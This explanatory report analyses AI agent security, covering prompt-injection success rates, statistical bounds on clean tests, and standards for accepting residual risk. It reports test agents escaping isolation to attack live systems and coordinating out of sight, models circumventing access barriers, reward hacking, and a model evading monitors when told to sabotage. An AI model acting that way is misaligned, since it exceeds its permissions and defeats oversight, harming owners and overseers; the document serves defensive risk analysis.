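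According to VentureBeat, 7.03% of single attack attempts against a later model, Opus 4.8, succeeded in a coding environment. The tests differed, and the attacker in the later one could adapt, so the results don't show that the later model was weaker. Testers can improve their attacks from one system card to the next, so the published success rate of attacks may rise even as a model becomes more resistant.

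A low attack success rate can result from a weak attacker as easily as from a strong defence. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 on a set of scenarios, the automated attacker GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of them, and human testers did so in 13%. Nasr and colleagues had earlier found the reverse, with a large group of people outperforming automated search.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that "very strong" attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The test probably involved an agent that uses tools, since Anthropic's system card for the model lists a Gray Swan benchmark for such agents.

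If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, at least one of k attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.047, this gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, especially for a hundred attempts, so attacks must keep failing against some targets and succeed fairly easily against others.

A simple model with two kinds of target fits the figures closely. In this model, attempts never succeed against 37% of targets, and each attempt against the rest has a 7.5% chance of success. The predicted success rates are 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. This does not prove that there are exactly two kinds of target, because a gradual range of difficulty would give a similar curve. A target that withstands a hundred attempts might also be compromised on the thousandth.

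Under this model, an owner whose agent is one of the weaker targets faces a 54% chance of a successful attack within ten attempts, compared with an average of 34%. She cannot tell from the average whether her agent is one of them. An attacker who keeps failing can also change the target, for example from a request for passwords to a false invoice.

The newer Gray Swan figures stop at 15 attempts, far fewer than the attacker had against Opus 4.5, so comparing the 2.0% for Opus 5 with the 63% for Opus 4.5 overstates the improvement. Much of the improvement is still real, since attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 5.5% of the time on the same test and with the same number of attempts as for Opus 5.

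### What a clean test proves

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. The true success rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation can estimate how high it might be.

If an attack works with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)^n. A high value of p would make a clean result very unlikely. The bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

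(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If an event never occurs in n independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its true rate, p, is no higher than about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
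| 129 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 720 | 0.4% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row corresponds to the browser test of Opus 5, the second to the coding test of Opus 4.6, and the third to the test of Claude Code's auto mode in which no attack worked.

A rate of 2.3% would be serious. If an agent opened 100 hostile pages, each with that chance of success, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one worked. The true rate for Opus 5 may be far lower, but 129 scenarios without a successful attack are too few to show this.

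If one attack succeeds in 30,000 trials, the upper bound on the attack success rate rises to about 1.6 in 10,000. Testers would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further successes, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. Developers will fix the weakness that the attack exposed. If they then rerun the same 30,000 attacks and all of them fail, the result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they have adjusted the system to those attacks, so a fair second test needs new ones.

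The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the agent will face. A hundred rewordings of one hostile email are closer to one trial than to a hundred. The second assumption is harder to satisfy because real attackers look for whatever the test left out, as Nasr and colleagues did when they broke published defences. The bound is therefore more reliable for accidents than for attacks. In either case, a test of a few hundred scenarios is too small to support a target of 1 in 10,000.

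### Agents that broke out of their tests

The most serious incident of 2026 involved no outside attacker. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on hard problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must find and use software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, several of the models escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and then entered Hugging Face's live systems.

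METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

These 700 agents shared a task, an environment and a message board, so statistically they are closer to one event with a common cause than to 700 independent observations. The incident is therefore strong evidence that such a break-in can happen, but it provides almost no evidence of how often.

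There was no second boundary that would have held after the first gave way, and no monitoring quick enough to stop the agents. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI has since tightened isolation and now monitors every run in which its most capable models use tools, with alerts going to staff who can stop the work.

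Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and entered an organisation's real systems without authorisation. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that the cases dated back to April. A working block on outside connections would have prevented them, and an earlier review of the records would have found them sooner.

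Developers now try to measure how often their models take such steps. After the break-in, OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets in the infrastructure around the hardest ExploitGym problems. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of cases, and Astra did so in none. Both models ran without the usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard challenges, so Astra's result does not show that it would respect every limit elsewhere.

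A milder test supports that caution. OpenAI gave the models simulated office work in which they ran into a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI thinks its other safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of these attempts. Still, even at Astra's rate, an agent will sometimes try to get around a barrier that protects something important.

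The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with internet access on and safety classifiers off. That is about 8%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could be from about 4% to 14%. The figure applies to agents without those classifiers and gives little indication of how often an ordinary agent takes such actions while sorting mail.

Gray Swan's tracker covers a related behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in a test to score well without doing the task. Fakti.bg reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google has one model near the bottom of this test and another, Gemini 4 Argon, at the top of the prompt injection test. An agent's resistance to outsiders does not show how it will behave when it gets stuck.

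Monitoring can reduce the harm from unsanctioned acts, but it may be getting harder. OpenAI found that Astra puts less incriminating information into its written reasoning than Sol does and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide. For an ordinary owner, a clean-looking record of the agent's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than a record of what the agent did.

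### A poisoned marketplace and a deleted inbox

OpenClaw users have suffered losses from two of the other causes. Early in 2026, attackers placed malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. Li, Shu and colleagues report that Koi Security's first audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. The total rose to 1,184 as the investigation widened.

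With 12% of skills malicious, someone who installed five at random would have had a 47% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. People don't choose skills at random, and the audit does not show how many people installed the malicious ones, so the 47% illustrates the scale of the problem but does not measure anyone's risk. The 12% is still more worrying than Cisco's 26%, because Cisco counted skills that were vulnerable rather than malicious.

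ClawHub did not require anyone to review a skill's code before publication. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, add that the marketplace had no rigorous automated audit and did not verify signatures. A signature would show who published a skill and that nobody had altered it since, but a criminal can sign a malicious skill too. A review can catch known malware, but some instructions in ordinary language look harmless until the agent follows them in a particular situation. An owner can reduce the remaining risk by installing few skills and running them where there is little to steal.

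Ying and colleagues also describe a widely reported case in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's entire inbox, even though the user had told it not to delete any emails. While the agent was working through a very long thread, the software shortened the conversation to make room and removed the user's instruction. Nobody attacked the agent, so a model more resistant to attack or a better filter for hostile text would not have helped.

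The rule against deletion existed only in the text the model read. If the agent's mail account had lacked permission to delete, the rule would still have held after the conversation was shortened. Other risks would remain, since an agent that can only read and send mail can still send the wrong message.

### How much hardening helps OpenClaw

To measure the benefit of hardening, researchers would run the same attacks on the same model under OpenClaw's default settings and its hardened baseline. They would also need to record how many ordinary tasks the agent completes under each configuration, because the baseline would do well on almost any test of harmful commands simply by removing the shell.

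Research on OpenClaw has focused more on cataloguing threats than on this comparison. Ying and colleagues propose a defence that checks add-ons before installation, runs tools in short-lived sandboxes and compares the agent's stated reasoning with what the operating system records. They call the design a theoretical blueprint, and in March 2026 they were still building it. Li, Shu and colleagues compared the features of eight agent platforms and found none that both ran on the owner's own machine and had security suitable for a large company. Their feature comparison can help someone choose a platform, but it does not measure how often attacks succeed.

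The nearest measurements come from Anthropic's products, where testers switched safeguards on and off:

| Model and setting | Attempts | Without added safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 1 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The safeguards cut the success rate of single attacks to between a sixth and a third of what it had been. When the attacker had 200 attempts, they cut it only to about three quarters. A safeguard that makes each attempt less likely to work mostly delays a patient attacker, so these results suggest that an owner gains more protection against chance encounters with hostile text than against someone who has targeted her.

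These safeguards differ from OpenClaw's hardening, which mostly restricts who can reach the agent and what it can do. An injection cannot make the agent use a tool that the owner has removed. It is uncertain how much harm attackers can still do with the tools the owner keeps, and this will vary by owner.

### From a published rate to one owner's machine

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach. To work out that probability from the percentages, an owner would have to know how many attacks her agent will face.

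At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, 50 hostile messages a year would give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 500 would give a 63% chance. Few owners know which message count is closer to their own, because an attack that the model ignores usually leaves no trace they would notice. These estimates also assume that attempts are independent, but the results for repeated attempts show that this is only a rough approximation.

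Published attack success rates can be higher than a particular owner would see. Testers often select attacks that have worked before, whereas much of the hostile text on the web was probably not written to target her agent. Some attacks that worked in a test also need a tool her agent lacks.

The rates can also understate the risk. The clean result for Opus 5 in the browser applies to Anthropic's own software, and someone who uses the same model in OpenClaw may not get that software's safeguards. OpenClaw adds its own long-term memory, skills and standing instructions, any of which may change how the model responds. An attacker who studies a particular user's setup can also write a text tailored to it, which no general benchmark would contain.

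Published research does not supply a conversion factor. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review of how agents fail, that studies use different tasks, threat models and ways of reporting, so their results are hard to compare directly. Multiplying a model's rate from one study by a safeguard's benefit from another would give a precise-looking number with little evidence to support it.

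An owner can learn more by copying her configuration to a separate virtual machine, filling it with invented files and passwords, and sending it hostile emails and documents of the kinds she worries about. If 300 varied attempts all fail, she can be fairly confident that such attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. If one works, she can see which file it reached and which safeguard it got past. The result holds only for the model, skills and settings she tested, so she would need to repeat the test after changing any of them.

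## How to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable

An owner can test an agent on a copy of her machine to learn roughly how often certain attacks succeed. To decide whether to run the agent on the real machine, she also needs to know what it is worth to her, how much she could lose, and who else would share the loss.

The remaining risk is acceptable when an accountable person has decided to bear it and stated why. An accountable person has the authority to refuse the risk and answers for the loss if it happens.

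Whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than how likely it is. Suppose a clinic's agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of publishing patients' records. That risk is low, but the clinic's director still has to decide whether to accept it. A researcher who runs an agent on an empty rented machine to watch attackers break in faces a very high chance of compromise, but she can reasonably accept it because she has little to lose there.

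A company can decide to accept a risk only if it knows about it. TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* points out that employees can install OpenClaw without administrator rights and that it produces no distinctive network traffic, so a company may be running the risk before anyone responsible knows. The article also cites researchers who found more than a million OpenClaw installations exposed to the public internet. Few of their owners are likely to have considered that exposure and accepted it.

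People can also reach opposite decisions about the same software. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* relays reports that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned staff against installing it on office devices, while a health research centre in Shenzhen ran a training session on it that thousands attended. Both decisions could be right, depending on what the machines hold. Sometimes the right decision is not to use an agent at all, as the NCSC advises for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

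### Four standards

Expected loss is the average yearly loss over many years like this one. The owner multiplies each possible loss L by its yearly probability p and adds the results:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

In an invented example, she faces a 2% chance each year of a leaked mailbox that would cost $40,000, a 10% chance of deleted files that would cost $3,000, and a 5% chance of a false payment of $2,000. Her expected loss is $800 + $300 + $100 = $1,200 a year. By this standard, the agent is worth running if it brings her more than that. Lampson applies the same idea when he advises balancing protection against the risk of loss.

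The Learned Hand rule applies this arithmetic to a single precaution. It comes from an American case of 1947 about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the barge's owner was at fault if the burden of a precaution, B, was less than the probability of the accident, P, times the injury, L:

B < P × L.

He concluded that the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so we compare the burden with the reduction in expected loss. If a backup costs $100 a year and cuts the expected yearly loss from deleted files from $300 to $30, it is worth buying because the $270 reduction exceeds the cost. Courts use the rule mainly to judge carelessness towards others, so L must include other people's losses.

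British safety law sets a stricter standard for whoever creates the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and regulators say the risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test goes back to a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed.

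The Learned Hand rule does not require a $500 precaution that saves $270. Under ALARP, an employer would probably have to take it, because a cost of less than twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, though the law sets no fixed ratio. The Act covers people's health and safety, not leaked mail, but an agent's owner can choose to favour precaution in the same way.

These three standards weigh costs against risks but don't specify who decides. The Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US government's standards agency, gives the decision to a senior manager called the authorising official. Staff first classify a system by the harm its failure could do, choose and install safeguards, and have an assessor test them. The official then reviews the security plan, the assessor's findings and a list of weaknesses still to fix, and decides whether to formally authorise the system to operate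 and on what conditions. The official takes formal responsibility for the remaining risk and may not delegate this acceptance. Staff keep monitoring the system afterwards, and a significant change can reopen the decision. The framework contains no formula for how much risk is too much, so the official still needs one of the other standards.

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires companies that handle personal data to provide a level of security "appropriate to the risk". A company may take the cost of safeguards into account. But the risk is to people's rights and freedoms, so a leak that would cost the company nothing can still be a serious risk.

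### A worked example

A consultant who works alone is choosing where to run her agent. All the figures are invented and cover one year.

| Setup | Benefit | Loss if the agent causes serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Her main laptop | $15,000 | $200,000 |
| A virtual machine with narrow credentials | $13,000 | $10,000 |
| A virtual machine with no credentials | $8,000 | $500 |

Let p be the yearly chance of one such compromise, through an attack or through the agent's own error, and assume for now that it is the same in every setup. The expected net value is the benefit minus p times the loss:

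| Yearly chance p | Main laptop | Narrow credentials | No credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | **$14,200** | $12,960 | $7,998 |
| 5% | $5,000 | **$12,500** | $7,975 |
| 20% | −$25,000 | **$11,000** | $7,900 |
| 60% | −$105,000 | $7,000 | **$7,700** |

The laptop and the narrow credentials are equally good when

15,000 − 200,000p = 13,000 − 10,000p,

which gives p = 2,000/190,000, or about 1.05%. Narrow and no credentials are equally good when

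13,000 − 10,000p = 8,000 − 500p,

which gives p = 5,000/9,500, or about 52.6%. Narrow credentials are therefore the best choice for any yearly chance of compromise between about 1% and 53%.

She cannot know p precisely. Published attack rates for a single model differ by a factor of more than a hundred, depending on the test, and she doesn't know how many hostile messages her agent will encounter. But she should choose the same setup whether p is estimated at 3% or 30%.

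The chance of compromise probably differs between setups, but this hardly changes the answer. If a compromise is less likely in the virtual machine than on the laptop, the threshold for leaving the laptop falls slightly, though never below 1%. Even if an agent without credentials caused no losses, narrow credentials would still be the better choice up to p = 50%.

Both break-even points come from the Learned Hand rule. Leaving the laptop costs her $2,000 of benefit and cuts the possible loss by $190,000. Removing the credentials costs another $5,000 and cuts the possible loss by a further $9,500. Under a standard like ALARP, she would take precautions at lower probabilities. If she refused a precaution only when it cost more than three times the expected loss it prevented, she would leave the laptop at about 0.35% and give up the credentials at about 17.5%.

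Now suppose she lets the agent with narrow credentials access her customers' records, and a leak would do $500,000 of damage. The possible loss rises from $10,000 to $510,000. If the benefit stays at $13,000 and the chance of compromise is 5%, the expected net value drops from $12,500 to −$12,500.

Narrow credentials are now never the best choice. If the agent on the laptop cannot reach the records, the laptop offers a larger benefit and a smaller loss than narrow credentials do. The laptop is then best below about 3.5%, and the virtual machine with no credentials is best above that. If the laptop agent can reach the records too, the switch to the virtual machine with no credentials comes at about 1%. Adding one credential has removed most of the value of the virtual machine's boundary, even though the boundary is as strong as before.

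She can use the same arithmetic to judge a single permission. At 5%, access to the records adds $25,000 a year to the expected loss, so it would have to bring at least that much extra benefit. But most compromises might never touch the records, and if fewer than about 18% exposed them, narrow credentials would again be the best choice at 5%. She would need some evidence that the share is that low, such as a service that releases one record at a time and stops after ten.

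### Losses nobody can recover from

In an expected-loss calculation, a 1% chance of losing $200,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $2,000. A large company that takes hundreds of such risks will lose close to the average, but a consultant with $150,000 in savings could lose her business the first time it happens. The risk also grows with repetition, so a 2% chance each year becomes about 18% over ten years.

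In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing money by its logarithm, so that each lost dollar hurts more when fewer remain. For an owner worth $210,000, this lowers the probability of loss at which she should leave the laptop from 1.05% to about 0.4%. An owner worth $185,000 or less should leave it at any probability above zero, because the loss would leave her with nothing.

An owner can reasonably begin by rejecting any setup whose worst loss she could not survive, unless she has good evidence that the chance of that loss is tiny. The exception is reasonable because people accept small chances of ruin whenever they drive. She can then compare the remaining setups by expected loss.

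Some losses, such as leaked private letters, can be priced only by guessing. It is better to list these separately and ask whether the agent needs the access that makes them possible.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Suppose leaked records would cause $500,000 of damage, with customers losing $480,000 through fraud and exposure and the consultant losing $20,000 in trade and legal costs. If she counts only her own losses, narrow credentials with access to the records put just $30,000 at risk. They look like the best choice if the chance of that loss is between about 1.2% and 17%, provided the laptop agent cannot reach the records. At 5%, she can expect to gain $11,500 a year, while her customers can expect to lose $24,000 and receive nothing.

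She can correct the sum by counting everyone's losses, but that doesn't mean the customers agreed to the risk. They gave her their addresses to get invoices. If the agent brought her $50,000 a year, the total at 5% would be positive, but the customers would still bear losses for her gain.

Requiring consent for every risk would be unworkable, because people constantly impose small risks on one another, and nobody can ask permission of everyone who has ever emailed them. But the consultant can tell a client what could go wrong and ask permission before the agent works on that client's records. If a leak would seriously hurt people she cannot ask, she has good reason to keep the agent away from their data or give it invented records instead.

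### Attackers who respond to the prize

The calculation also treats the chance of compromise as fixed, but attackers choose their targets. Once they learn that the agent can reach customers' records, they have more reason to spend a week attacking it. If p rises from 0.5% to 5% as a result, while the possible loss grows about 50 times, the expected loss goes from $50 to $25,500, an increase of about 500 times.

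The chance can also jump for reasons unrelated to her, such as the publication of an attack that works on a popular model. An owner is therefore safer with a setup that is best over a wide range of probabilities. Without the customers' records, narrow credentials would remain the best choice even if attackers pushed her risk from 5% to 50%. The laptop is best only below about 1%, so a modest error in her estimate or one new attack is enough to make it the wrong choice.

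### Benefits claimed by those who do not bear the loss

Estimates of the benefit can mislead as much as estimates of the risk. If someone values the laptop setup at $23,000 instead of $15,000, the risk at which she should stop using it rises from about 1% to more than 5%. In a company, the employee who saves an hour a day may estimate the benefit, while the employer and its customers would bear the loss. A vendor gains from every installation and usually pays for little of the damage.

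Security staff can have the opposite bias, because they take the blame for a break-in but seldom for slowing other people's work. In *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, the consultancy Thoughtworks says it restricts OpenClaw on the computers it manages, but doubts it can do so indefinitely if such agents are as productive as their supporters claim.

Owners can replace some of these claims with a measurement. The consultant could run the agent in the virtual machine for a month, note every task that failed for lack of access, and estimate what each would have been worth. If the total is $150, the laptop's extra benefit is about $1,800 a year, close to the $2,000 in the example.

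### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). These countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the guidance as the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on such systems. It is not legally binding, but Mayer Brown thinks it may influence regulators and industry standards.

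The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems". It says organisations should start with clearly defined tasks, widen access in stages and withdraw it after failures. Until security practices and tests mature, they should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

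The agencies have a good reason for this order. They warn that current ways of testing agents can miss critical problems and make reliable validation "nearly impossible". If nobody can measure the chance of a compromise, an organisation does better to limit the loss it would cause.

The guidance also covers how to organise the decision:

- Written policies name who owns the risk and who is legally accountable.
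- Staff grade the agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.
- A person approves actions for which an error would be costly, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.
- Designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and the agent has no say in this.
- The agent cannot change its own privileges or write to the logs.

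One of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios shows how a risk can go unnoticed. To save effort, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because the actions appear under the agent's trusted identity.

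The agencies also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task before they decide to automate it. A comparison of setups leaves out these options, which may carry less risk than using an agent.

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, but they set no threshold for "low-risk". They also recommend that several agents and a person jointly approve high-stakes actions, which is hard to reconcile with that limit. Perhaps they expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise, or want protection in case a routine task leads to a high-stakes action.

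For the consultant, the guidance clearly rules out the main laptop and access to customers' records, as does her own calculation at a 5% chance of compromise. Without the records, the guidance and her calculation may disagree. If even her narrow credentials count as sensitive, following the guidance would cost her $4,525 a year in expected value at 5%, to reduce a possible $10,000 loss that she could afford. The agencies' caution is easier to justify for the governments, critical infrastructure and industry they wrote for, where a failure usually harms other people.

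### OpenClaw's default and the case for it

By default, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on the host without asking, and it advises owners to tighten this setting "only when your threat model needs approval or allowlist guardrails". According to OpenClaw, an agent with the message tool can also send messages across different conversations and messaging services by default.

There is a serious case for OpenClaw's defaults. Someone who installs the agent for herself gets most of the benefit and bears much of the loss, so how much risk to accept is largely her choice. OpenClaw presents itself as one product for both a person with one laptop and a company team with a hardened installation, differing only in configuration, and the defaults suit the single user. Approval prompts might not have protected her much anyway, since Anthropic's testers seldom refused a dangerous command.

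A default matters most to owners who never look at it, and those owners have not accepted the risk. OpenClaw's default is also hard to reconcile with its documentation of May 2026, which advises starting with the smallest access that works. Nor can an owner consent for the friends whose messages are in her mailbox, or for contacts who receive a fraudulent message in her name. Jamieson O'Reilly, OpenClaw's security adviser, told Infosecurity Magazine that "by no means" would he give an OpenClaw agent "unfettered access to my business".

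Whether the default is reasonable depends on the machine. On a virtual machine that the owner could delete without regret, approval prompts would mostly slow the agent down. On her everyday laptop, the same default puts her in the riskiest of the three setups, perhaps without her knowing she had a choice. OpenClaw's documentation includes stricter examples, such as a family or work agent with a sandbox and read-only tools, and a public agent with no access to files or a shell. When OpenAI runs persistent agents of this kind, it likewise combines sandboxing with automatic review, monitoring and a separate identity for each agent.

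Thoughtworks describes sandboxing as a choice about what an owner is happy to let the agent access and lose. An installer could present that choice by prompting the owner to say what else is on the machine before it turns on unrestricted commands. Answering would take her a minute and make her aware of the risk.

### Questions to answer in writing before granting root

TechTarget advises companies to decide in advance which teams may run OpenClaw, which data it may access and which connections they approve. It also recommends treating each installation like a privileged account, which means approving it formally, reviewing it regularly and removing it when it is no longer needed. A person working alone can write down much the same rules on one page.

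The recovery plan is worth rehearsing. OpenClaw's incident instructions are to stop the agent, close outside access to it, replace every credential that may have leaked, and then read the logs and recent configuration changes. An owner who tries this once before an incident will find out whether she can still reach the machine and knows where all the credentials are.

The sample answers below are for the consultant's agent when it has narrow credentials and is not yet connected to customers' records. If the consultant cannot answer a question, she should not give the agent root access until she can.

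| Question | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Which task needs root, and could something simpler do it? | Installing and testing new software for two projects. A fixed script would not work, because the software changes each time. |
| What must never happen? | Project files leave the virtual machine without the owner's approval. |
| Whose text will the agent read? | Web pages and software documentation, so potentially any stranger's. No email. |
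| What can it reach, and what is the worst that each credential allows? | Copies of two project folders, and a key that can propose changes to one code repository but cannot publish or delete anything. |
| What limits the agent, and can it change those limits? | The hypervisor and a network allowlist on the host. It can change neither unless the boundary has a flaw. |
| What is the largest plausible loss, and could the owner survive it? | $10,000, mostly repeated work and compensation. Her savings would cover it. |
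| Which losses are irreversible? | A leak of either project folder. |
| Who else could suffer, and have they agreed? | Two clients. Both have read this page and agreed in writing. |
| What is the plausible yearly chance of a compromise, and does the choice change within that range? | Between 3% and 30%. The choice is the same throughout. |
| Which actions need approval, and who decided that? | Sending anything to a client or adding a destination to the allowlist. The owner wrote the list, and the agent cannot edit it. |
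| How would someone notice a problem, stop the agent and recover? | The host records every connection and alerts the owner's phone. She can stop the virtual machine from there, cancel the key and restore a backup. Her last rehearsal took 25 minutes. |
| Who accepts the risk, until when, and what would reopen the decision? | The owner, by signature, for six months. A new credential, model, skill or kind of data reopens it at once. |
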